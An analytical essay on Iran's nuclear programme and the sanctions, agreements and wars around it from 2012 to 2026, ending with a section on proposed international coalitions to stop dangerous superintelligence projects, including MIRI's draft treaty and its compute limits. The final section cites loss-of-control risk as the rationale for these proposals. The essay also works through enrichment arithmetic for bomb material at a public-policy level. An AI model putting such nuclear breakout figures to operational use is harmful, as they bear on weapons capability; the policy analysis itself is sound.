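Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who was on good terms with both the American and Iranian governments, had offered to pass messages between them. In July 2012 two American officials met Iranian diplomats secretly in Muscat, the Omani capital. Ali Akbar Salehi, then Iran's foreign minister, later said he had persuaded Khamenei to allow the contact, on condition that it dealt only with the nuclear issue and did not drag on without results.

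The more important meeting took place in Muscat in March 2013. William Burns, an American diplomat who had earlier negotiated with Libya, told the Iranians that the United States would explore a limited enrichment programme inside Iran, under strict inspection, as part of a final agreement. The United States had resisted any Iranian enrichment for a decade, and every Security Council resolution had demanded that Iran suspend it. In a speech in June 2015 Khamenei said that he had agreed to the talks after an intermediary told him that Washington would accept Iran as a nuclear power and lift the sanctions. Burns's memoir describes the same change of policy, though Khamenei had reason to present the talks as an American retreat.

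Rouhani won Iran's presidential election on 14 June with just over half the vote. He had promised to end Iran's isolation, and liked to say that centrifuges should turn, but so should people's lives. Ahmadinejad could not run again, and the candidate closest to his nuclear policy, the chief negotiator Saeed Jalili, received about 11 per cent. In a televised debate another conservative, Ali Akbar Velayati, who advised Khamenei on foreign affairs, had told Jalili that his diplomacy had brought no progress and more sanctions.

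Rouhani made Zarif his foreign minister and put him in charge of the talks. In September Khamenei publicly endorsed "heroic flexibility" in diplomacy. The secret meetings with the Americans produced much of an interim agreement before the other five powers learned how far the meetings had gone. When the text reached the full group in Geneva in November, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, objected that it was too lenient, especially about the Arak reactor, and the talks took two more weeks.

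The Joint Plan of Action of 24 November 2013 froze most of the programme in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief. Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent and agreed to dilute or convert its 20 per cent material. The six accepted that a final deal would include a "mutually defined enrichment programme". The Iran Primer's *Iran and the European Union* credits the EU's foreign policy chiefs, Catherine Ashton and then Federica Mogherini, with leading the formal talks. This gave the talks a chair who was neither American nor Iranian, but the central bargain was between Washington and Tehran.

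### What the agreement required

Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

| | Before the talks ended | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to about 20% until January 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
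| Fordow, an underground plant near Qom | Enriching | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Time to make one bomb's material | Two to three months | At least a year | 10 years |

Iran also agreed to remove the core of the Arak reactor and redesign the reactor to produce very little plutonium, the other material used in bombs. It agreed to let inspectors into its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25.

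The yearlong delay results from the combined limits on centrifuges and uranium. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and making that much at weapon grade from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. Iran's basic centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Enriching the permitted 300 kilograms of uranium has already taken about 900 units, which leaves 4,500, or about a year's work. Before the agreement, Iran had nearly four times as many centrifuges and a stock more than thirty times as large, so it had already done much of the work.

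Iran put its surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA seals instead of destroying them. Critics disliked this, and disliked the agreement's expiry dates even more, because the time Iran needed to build a bomb would shrink again after ten years. For Iran, the stored machines were insurance in case the other side stopped keeping its promises.

Sanctions relief came in stages. On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231. Iran had to carry out its main nuclear commitments before receiving most of the benefits. When the IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done so, the Council ended its earlier sanctions resolutions, the EU lifted its oil embargo and most banking restrictions, and the United States stopped applying its nuclear-related secondary sanctions. The UN kept limits on arms sales until October 2020 and on missile technology until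 October 2023, when the EU and the United States were to end further sanctions. The Council was to close the case in October 2025, unless a participant's complaint had triggered snapback by then (UN News (2025)).

The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, and still barred American companies from most kinds of business with Iran. Many foreign banks therefore stayed away. Davenport notes that lifting sanctions did not bring Iran the gains it expected, and that investment guarantees could have added to the relief.

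The American promise was also weak because Obama's successor could revoke it. Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, because he could not have won the required two-thirds majority. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". In Pauly's terms, Congress contained spoilers whom the president could keep out of the negotiations but not out of power. The other five governments could back the promise with a Security Council resolution and their own trade, but they could not bind the next president.

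### Why Iran agreed

In 2014, while the talks continued, Gary Hufbauer graded the Iran sanctions "a marginal failure" in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*. He wrote that they had contributed to Rouhani's election but had not yet changed Iran's nuclear ambitions. He counts partial achievement of a goal as success, so the 2015 agreement would probably have raised his grade. People who accept that the sanctions helped still disagree about which part of the policy mattered.

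Supporters of broad coalitions credit the agreement to the unity of the six powers. Millar and colleagues call it a "textbook case" of multilateral sanctions combined with incentives. Because the six were united, Europe could join the sanctions, and Iran could not credibly tell other governments that only America objected to its enrichment. But the UN's own measures had little visible effect on the programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. Hufbauer argues that gradual sanctions give a government time to rally its people, and he would have preferred heavy sanctions in 2007 to a slower effort to gather more members. It is doubtful that Europe would have joined them without the UN resolutions.

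American financial power better explains the economic damage of 2012, and Iran began serious bargaining soon afterwards. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer in the same collection, thought that the new financial sanctions, together with sabotage and cyberattacks, had brought Iran into negotiations. But Iran installed many of its centrifuges while those sanctions were hurting it most, perhaps to have more to trade. The sanctions also did not get Iran to end enrichment, which was the original demand, and the first secret meeting took place in July 2012, before they had their full effect on the economy.

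Accepting Iranian enrichment removed the point on which earlier negotiations had failed. Iran had rejected the 2006 offer over enrichment, and it signed an interim deal eight months after Burns raised the concession in Muscat. The concession alone was probably not enough, though. The 2009 fuel swap would also have let Iran keep enriching, at least temporarily, but Iranian politicians blocked it at a time when oil revenue was healthy. Iran also got less in 2015 than it had proposed in 2005. Its proposal started with 3,000 centrifuges, with many more to follow, whereas the JCPOA capped the number at 5,060 for a decade under closer inspection.

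Rouhani wanted a deal, and the voters who elected him expected one. Millar and colleagues stress that earlier suspension-for-suspension offers had failed with Ahmadinejad. However, Khamenei had authorised the Oman talks while Ahmadinejad was still president, so the election cannot have started the change in Iran's position. The election probably sped up that change and made it easier to defend at home, and the economic crisis was one reason Rouhani won.

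A combination of these causes best fits the order of events. Sanctions made it harder for Iran to refuse a deal, the American shift on enrichment made a deal easier to accept, and the election brought in officials ready to conclude one. The coalition's breadth mattered mainly because it brought Europe into the sanctions and gave Iran several signatories to hold to the agreement. There is less evidence that it calmed Iranian fears, since Khamenei and most of the public still saw themselves as facing one adversary, the United States, and Iran made its most important move in private talks with the Americans.

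## Iran: unilateral pressure, disputed UN sanctions and war, 2018–2026

On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected that many of the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported abroad. The other signatories opposed his decision. For the next few years the United States alone imposed sanctions as heavy as a coalition's, which allows a comparison with 2012 and 2013, when Europe took part.

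### Sanctions without a coalition

The United States reimposed its secondary sanctions in August and November 2018. It gave eight buyers of Iranian oil, including China, India and Turkey, six-month exemptions so they could reduce their purchases, and ended the exemptions in May 2019. Tanker trackers estimated that Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in April 2018 to less than half a million by mid-2019.

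Sanctions relief now depended on much more than nuclear limits. In May 2018 the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands, including that Iran end enrichment altogether, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles, pull its forces out of Syria and stop supporting groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon.

The European Union made it illegal for its companies to comply with the American sanctions. Most complied anyway, to keep their access to American banks and customers. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a large Iranian gas project within months.

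In January 2019 the E3 set up a company called INSTEX to keep some trade with Iran going without dollars. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, for example, INSTEX would have the Italian firm pay the German one, and a partner company in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio grower. No money would cross the border, so the United States would have no bank to punish. But the scheme needed Iranian exports to balance the European ones, and Iran's main export was oil, which European companies no longer dared to buy. INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

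| | 2012–2013 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed oil sanctions | United States and European Union | United States |
| UN Security Council | Had sanctioned Iran four times | Turned down an American attempt to restore sanctions |
| Crude exports, barrels a day | From about 2.5 million to 1.1 million | From about 2.5 million to under 0.5 million |
| American demand | Limits on enrichment, from March 2013 | No enrichment, and changes to missile and regional policy |
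| Iran's response | Interim agreement in November 2013 | Breaches of the limits from July 2019 |

The later sanctions cut Iran's exports more deeply but won no nuclear concession, so economic pressure alone cannot explain the 2013 agreement. However, the United States also made different demands in the later period, including an end to enrichment and a new policy in Syria, and a coalition that made those demands might have failed as well.

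### Iran's uranium before and after the withdrawal

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, hoping that Europe would make up for the lost trade. On 8 May 2019, six days after the oil exemptions ended, President Rouhani announced that Iran would abandon the limits in stages sixty days apart and return to them if it got economic relief. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July and resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. In January 2020, two days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran said that it would no longer accept any limit on its centrifuges.

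Iran took two larger steps after attacks that it blamed on Israel. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Parliament responded with a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent and fewer inspections, over the objections of Rouhani's government. On 11 April 2021 sabotage cut the power at the Natanz enrichment plant, and five days later Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

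The IAEA's quarterly reports show how the stock grew, measured by the mass of uranium alone. The agreement's 300-kilogram limit also included the fluorine in the gas that centrifuges use, so it was equivalent to about 203 kilograms by the IAEA's measure.

| Date | Highest enrichment level | Total enriched uranium | Of which up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 agreement | 20% (until January 2014) | About 6,800 kg | None |
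| May 2018 | 3.67% | 124 kg | None |
| May 2019 | 3.67% | 174 kg | None |
| November 2020 | 4.5% | 2,443 kg | None |
| May 2023 | 60% | 4,745 kg | 114 kg |
| June 2025 | 60% | 9,875 kg | 441 kg |

The total stock did not pass its pre-agreement level until about 2024, but by then the uranium was much closer to weapon grade. The 441 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs. Enriching one bomb's material from 60 per cent to weapon grade takes only about 60 separative work units, against about 5,400 from natural uranium, because most enrichment work is done in the early stages. The 5,060 basic centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have done those 60 units in less than a week.

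President Joe Biden tried to return to the agreement, and in 2022 negotiators came close. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next American president would not withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give. The French ambassador later blamed Iran for the failure, telling the Security Council that Iran had turned down viable proposals in 2021 and 2022, according to a machine-generated transcript (UN Transcripts, *Security Council, 10168th meeting*, 2026).

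### The American snapback of 2020

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, lets any "participant" restore the old UN sanctions through a process called snapback. In August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, the United States tried to use this power. It had first asked the Security Council to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was about to expire, but only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained.

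Six days later Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in breach. He argued that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and had never been amended. Thirteen of the other fourteen members replied that a state that had left the agreement could not use its procedures. The Council's president said he was not in a position to take further action because the members disagreed. Washington declared in September that UN sanctions were back in force, but almost no other government acted on the claim. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

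Iran was less isolated in 2020 than in 2012, when the Security Council was united on sanctions, because Washington's closest allies now sided with it in the dispute over UN sanctions. Yet by then it had accumulated twelve times as much enriched uranium as the nuclear agreement allowed, and the stockpile was still growing. This suggests that isolation was not what drove its programme.

### How snapback reverses the veto

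Normally a permanent member uses its veto to stop the Council from imposing sanctions. The negotiators of 2015 expected that Russia or China would use theirs to protect Iran if it cheated, so they changed what the Council would vote on. Mishra, in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, describes the procedure, which works like this:

1. A participant notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
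2. Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member drafts one, the president has to.
3. Like any other, this resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If it fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

A veto at the third step therefore restores sanctions. Any one of the five permanent members can bring them back, even if the other four vote to continue the relief.

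The E3 sent their snapback notification on 28 August 2025. By then the European governments had moved much closer to Washington's view. Iran had supplied drones that Russia used against Ukraine, had limited inspections and had no plausible civilian use for its 60 per cent uranium. The E3 also faced a deadline, because snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October. The American ambassador recalled in UN Transcripts' *Security Council, 10120th meeting* (2026) that the E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, met its obligations to the IAEA and resumed direct talks with the United States. He said Iran rejected all three conditions.

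Iran disputes this. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that Iran had signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, and that American pressure had undone an understanding he had reached with his French counterpart. Sedehi, an Oxford researcher in international law, sets out these claims in *UN Sanctions on Iran*.

On 19 September, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted in the Council for a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to allow more talks, but their draft also fell short of nine votes. The E3 and the United States hold that six older resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT on 28 September.

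Snapback restored the UN arms embargo, the ban on enrichment, the limits on missile work, and the travel bans and asset freezes. In *Snapback*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Darya Dolzikova doubted that this added much economic pressure, since most of the pressure already came from American sanctions. She saw snapback partly as a collective rebuke, and thought the split among the Security Council's permanent members weakened it by showing Iran that it still had powerful friends.

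### Did the sanctions return?

Massoud reports in *Russia rejects return of UN sanctions on Iran* that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said governments would be living in "two parallel realities". In his view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, permanently ending the UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China gave three main reasons for this view.

They said the E3 had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. Under paragraph 36, a complaint goes to a joint commission for 15 days, then to foreign ministers for 15 and to an advisory board for another 15, after which the commission has five days to consider the board's opinion. A state may go to the Council only after that. The E3 opened this process in 2020, but Sedehi notes that the commission never met. He adds that the E3 had told Iran it had to exhaust the same procedure before abandoning its limits. The steps take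 50 days if they run one after another, and snapback takes another 30, so the E3 would have had to start by 30 July to finish before the resolution expired.

They also accused the E3 of acting in bad faith and argued that a state that breaks an agreement cannot enforce it, which lawyers call the clean hands doctrine. They said the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised trade and had kept sanctions due to be lifted in October 2023. The International Court of Justice has been wary of this doctrine, and Sedehi thinks an argument from reciprocity and good faith would serve Iran better.

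The E3 rely on the wording of Resolution 2231. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, said that paragraph 11 requires only that a participant give notice of an issue it "believes" to be significant non-performance. France argued that the Europeans had done everything they could to keep their commitments, while Iran had broken its own from 2019. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force and restored the sanctions committee's web page, which Russia called a breach of the Secretariat's duty to be neutral.

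The wording of paragraph 11 favours the E3, since it mentions no earlier steps and leaves the judgement to the complaining state. Dolzikova thinks the E3 are fully within their rights and that it is unprecedented for permanent members to refuse to accept the outcome of a Council vote. But the agreement is an annex to the resolution, so there is some basis for the claim that the two belong together. No court has ruled on the question. Whatever the text allows, the result is hard to present as the application of a neutral rule, because American sanctions did most to provoke Iran's breaches.

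### A sanctions committee that cannot act

The restored resolutions include 1737, which set up a committee of all fifteen Council members to run the sanctions. It decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects within ten days. Either Russia or China can therefore stop it from adding names to its lists, responding to violations or even adopting an agenda.

They could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. In March and June 2026 they demanded votes on whether to hold such a meeting, and lost each time with eleven members against them. They did block the committee's quarterly reports. The American ambassador replied that governments do not object to the reports of a committee that does not exist. Russia says it was only resisting an illegal pretence. In June it also accused European members of holding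 up the appointment of chairs for all the Council's sanctions committees by insisting that the list include the Iran committee. That dispute helps explain why the committee on North Korea has no chair either.

The Panel of Experts that should have monitored the sanctions never began work. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that Security Council members had to agree on its specialists by consensus and had appointed none in a year. Russia and China vetoed the extension of its mandate on 17 September 2026, while eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The veto therefore interrupted no monitoring, whereas Russia's earlier veto of the North Korea panel ended work that was under way.

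Governments can still choose to enforce the sanctions. France said that countries from several regions had begun to do so and were sending the committee requests for exemptions. The American ambassador accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in early 2026 in breach of the restored arms embargo, but the committee could not take up the complaint. A week before the veto, an American envoy said that Washington would discuss with partners how to strengthen the sanctions (Kossaify 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The obvious model for such cooperation is MSMT, which monitors the North Korea sanctions.

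### Two wars and a memorandum

In spring 2025 the United States and Iran held five rounds of talks, mediated by Oman, and planned a sixth for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. American aircraft joined the campaign on 22 June, and it destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

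Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not into any site that had been bombed.

A much larger war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours, closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and attacked ships there. The British ambassador told the Security Council in March that these neighbours had taken no part in the attack on Iran. The Council condemned Iran's attacks in Resolution 2817, which Britain co-sponsored with 135 other countries. Although Iran had been attacked first, a broad group of states soon objected to its response.

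The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April, although the United States kept up a naval blockade. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding. An American official read it out to reporters, and Brennan (2026), in *US reads terms of memorandum of understanding to reporters*, gives the transcript. Its main terms were these:

- Both countries and "their allies" would end military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon.
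- The United States would lift the blockade within 30 days and let Iran export oil, and Iran would make its best efforts to keep ships safe in the strait.
- The two would negotiate a final deal within 60 days. It would include at least 300 billion dollars for reconstruction and a schedule for ending all sanctions, including those of the UN.
- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. At a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, and would discuss future enrichment.

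The memorandum shows the limits of a promise by one government. The United States promised to end Security Council resolutions, which only the Council can do, and Britain and France, which have vetoes there, did not sign. Israel, a spoiler in Pauly's terms, did not sign either, although the memorandum committed America's allies to stop fighting. Three days after the signing, Iran said that the strait was closed because of deadly attacks in Lebanon and accused the United States and Israel of breaking the deal, as Brennan (2026) reports in *US CENTCOM says Iran does not control the Strait of Hormuz*.

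The two governments agreed on 28 June to stop their strikes, but by mid-July American forces were bombing Iran every night. On 18 July Iran suspended its commitments, according to ABC News' *Iran says its suspending MOU commitments, accuses US of violating agreement* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the war is over. The heaviest fighting has stopped, but the United States and Iran are still attacking each other. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says that the memorandum ended the war in June, but in September the United States destroyed five Iranian tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 3 December American forces destroyed a drone trying to lay mines in the strait, the second in a week. The blockade had by then turned back at least 163 ships.

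They also disagree about whether the attacks were lawful. The Arms Control Association calls both the June 2025 and the February 2026 strikes illegal, and Russia called them aggression. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Dolzikova wrote that the Council should arguably have voted on whether those strikes met the criteria for self-defence. The Council held no such vote, and an American veto would have decided the result.

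### What inspectors can no longer see

The IAEA cannot say how much of the 441 kilograms survived. It believes that Iran still has more than 200 kilograms in tunnels at Isfahan and Natanz, according to the Persian-language service Radio Farda's *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل*. That amount would be enough for four or five bombs if enriched further.

When the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, Iran's foreign ministry said that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks explain the lack of access to the bombed sites, but not the Board's original finding, which came a day before they began and concerned much older traces. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that safe access was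 "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said two weeks later that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran thus hopes to bargain with inspections it already owes under the NPT.

In its November report the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is, whether it works or whether it holds nuclear material. It also reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels. Two days before the report, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The June memorandum did not require the uranium to leave, so the statement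 did not rule out dilution inside Iran.

Leaving the NPT would take three months' notice and would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors. In September 2026 a member of parliament filed an urgent bill to withdraw. Another member, who sits on the national security committee, said senior officials had directed that Iran stay in the treaty, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto's report *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating the idea could be harmful.

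Pressure to withdraw from the NPT continued in November. A senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). The head of parliament's security committee said that it could pass the law quickly once the leadership decided, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, in *В Иране заявили о готовности законодательно оформить выход из ДНЯО* (2026). Members of parliament had made similar threats before snapback in 2025. So far, threatening to withdraw has been more useful to Iran than withdrawing would be, since withdrawal would give Israel and the United States a reason to attack again and might embarrass Russia and China.

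### Was Iran more cornered when the pressure came from one rival?

Some Iranian officials suggested that outside pressure could lead Iran to build a bomb. In February 2021 the intelligence minister, Mahmoud Alavi, compared Iran to a cat that behaves differently when cornered, and said that if others pushed Iran towards a bomb, the fault would be theirs. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. Iranian officials had seldom spoken so openly about building a bomb during the years of UN sanctions. But both men had reason to exaggerate. Alavi spoke while Biden was deciding whether to lift sanctions, and Kharrazi wanted to deter an Israeli attack.

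Iran's actions up to 2020 look more like bargaining. It waited a year, announced each breach in advance and promised to reverse it, which a government would not do if it thought waiting was worse than gambling. Iran did take some risks. It shot down an American drone in June 2019, and the United States and the E3 held it responsible for an attack on Saudi oil plants that September. But it stayed in the NPT, and in March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building a weapon, although by then it could have made the material for one within days.

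After the attack of 2026 Iran took far greater risks, including missile strikes on neighbours that had not attacked it, but its leaders did not sound desperate. When Vice President JD Vance wrote in the autumn to propose direct talks, Mohsen Rezaei, the security council's secretary, called the letter a sign of the nation's "strength and victory". A government that has just lost its supreme leader needs to look strong, so such language is weak evidence of what its members believe. Closing the strait had also given Iran a way to hurt its enemies that it had never used during the years of UN sanctions.

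Several other things changed after 2018, and each could account for part of Iran's escalation.

Israeli attacks are the most plausible explanation for Iran's jumps to 20 and 60 per cent enrichment, which followed Fakhrizadeh's killing and the Natanz sabotage. Iran made the second jump while negotiating with an American president who wanted to restore the agreement. But sabotage and assassinations also accompanied the broad sanctions of 2010 to 2012, when the P5+1 were united, and Iran did not go above 20 per cent then.

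Domestic politics also pushed Iran toward more enrichment. Hard-liners won the parliamentary election of 2020, after the authorities had disqualified many of their opponents, and passed the enrichment law that President Rouhani had resisted. They won the presidency in 2021. Their rise was partly a result of American pressure, because the withdrawal from the nuclear agreement had discredited Rouhani, who had promised that it would bring economic benefits.

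Iran's engineers had also become more skilled. By 2021 they were running centrifuges several times as productive as the basic model and could enrich uranium to 60 per cent far more easily than in 2011. These advances enabled Iran to go further than before, but they do not explain its decision to do so.

The collapse of trust is the hardest cause to separate from unilateral pressure, because the same decision produced both. In 2018 Iran lost the sanctions relief it had been promised, even though it was complying. The European signatories wanted to keep the promise but could not make their companies trade with Iran, so having several guarantors did little to protect Iran from the one that controlled the dollar. When Iran asked for a stronger guarantee in 2022, nobody could provide it. In December 2026 Araghchi said of the latest stalemate, "There is no trust", according to ABC News' *Iran live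 updates* (2026).

Coalition pressure had not stopped the programme either, since the programme kept growing under the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2013. Iran held back while it had an agreement and believed the other side would keep it. Whether compliance brought sanctions relief mattered more than how many governments applied the pressure, though the 2015 promise was easier to believe coming from six powers than it would have been from the United States alone.

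Iran was also not especially isolated while its enriched uranium stock grew fastest. China bought most of its oil exports, which had recovered to about 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024. Iran joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, both of which include Russia and China, and restored relations with Saudi Arabia. Like North Korea, it expanded its nuclear programme while friendly states helped it withstand the pressure.

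The period least affected by these other causes runs from the American withdrawal in May 2018 to Fakhrizadeh's death in November 2020. In those thirty months Iran abandoned the limit on its stock but did not enrich above 4.5 per cent. Unilateral sanctions and the broken promise behind them can fairly be blamed for that much. After the attacks on its scientists and plants, Iran produced the uranium that could most quickly be turned into a bomb. The wars of 2025 and 2026 have made it impossible to tell what sanctions of any kind would have achieved since.

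## Proposed coalitions against a dangerous AI project

Some researchers want governments to stop certain AI projects much as they have tried to stop nuclear programmes. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system might enable a state to disarm its rivals, or endanger everybody if the state lost control of it. A rogue AI project is one that others judge catastrophically dangerous and whose developer, a state or company, refuses agreed limits. The term does not refer to an AI system that has escaped control.

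The most important targets would be much stronger than Iraq, Libya or Iran. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and both governments have nuclear weapons, Security Council vetoes and reasons to fear each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that joins an AI race may lose it, start a war, or win and then lose control of what it has built. The paper adds that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

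Three proposals deal with this problem in different ways.

| | Agreement led by the United States and China | Middle-power plan | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | The two superpowers, then as many states as possible | Other states, once members hold 20% of world output and 20% of world population | Any rival capable of sabotage; nobody joins anything |
| What triggers action | Training above set limits, unmonitored chips, banned research | AI research that crosses agreed red lines outside an inspection system | A bid for dominance, above all AI research that runs without people |
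| Penalties | Sanctions, then cyber or military action as a last resort | Rising trade penalties up to full isolation; a claimed right of self-defence in extreme cases | Sabotage, with the threat of strikes and wider conflict |
| Way out | Stop, and give up or open up the chips | Join the inspection system | Stop the dangerous work and let rivals see that it has stopped |

### An agreement led by the United States and China

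The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. To prevent this, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimated that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so both countries have to lead the agreement. The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would track AI chips roughly as the IAEA tracks nuclear material.

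The treaty's main limits would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary*, inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into a monitored facility. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had already used about four times as much computing as the upper limit would allow.

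The draft also restricts research, because better methods would soon make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. They think governments could police the ban because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, whom inspectors could interview.

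If a member breaks the rules, the Council can demand closer monitoring, make it hand over chips or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence may act against it, whether or not the target has joined. Unless time is short, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may use cyber operations, seize chips or attack the facilities. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not seek territory or regime change.

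On paper, the draft offers a better way out than South Africa or Iraq got. It ties the use of force to one demand and rules out regime change, the assurance that Libya's negotiators kept asking for.

The draft's weak point is that an attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts, but a smaller member would have no comparable protection.

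Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give twelve months' notice, instead of three, and give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under supervision. Other members could still attack it afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. The agreement would last until researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

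Under MIRI's proposal, states that join would get supervised access to computing for useful purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. States that stay out would lose access to advanced chips, and their AI services would face import bans. MIRI expects the chips they already have to wear out or become obsolete.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can treat such states, although sanctions and sabotage stopped neither programme. It also concedes that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before others could stop it. Members that doubted they could stop that state might then leave the agreement and race too.

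A small state facing this coalition would have no great power to turn to. North Korea has always had China, but a country that defied both the United States and China would have good reason to feel encircled. The agreement would be easier to accept than the NPT in one respect, because its two leading states would give up the same technology they deny to others. That weakens the charge of colonialism that Paul raised against the nuclear powers, though two governments would still write the rules. The agreement could also calm relations between the United States and China, as each would see the other stop.

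### Trade penalties from the middle powers

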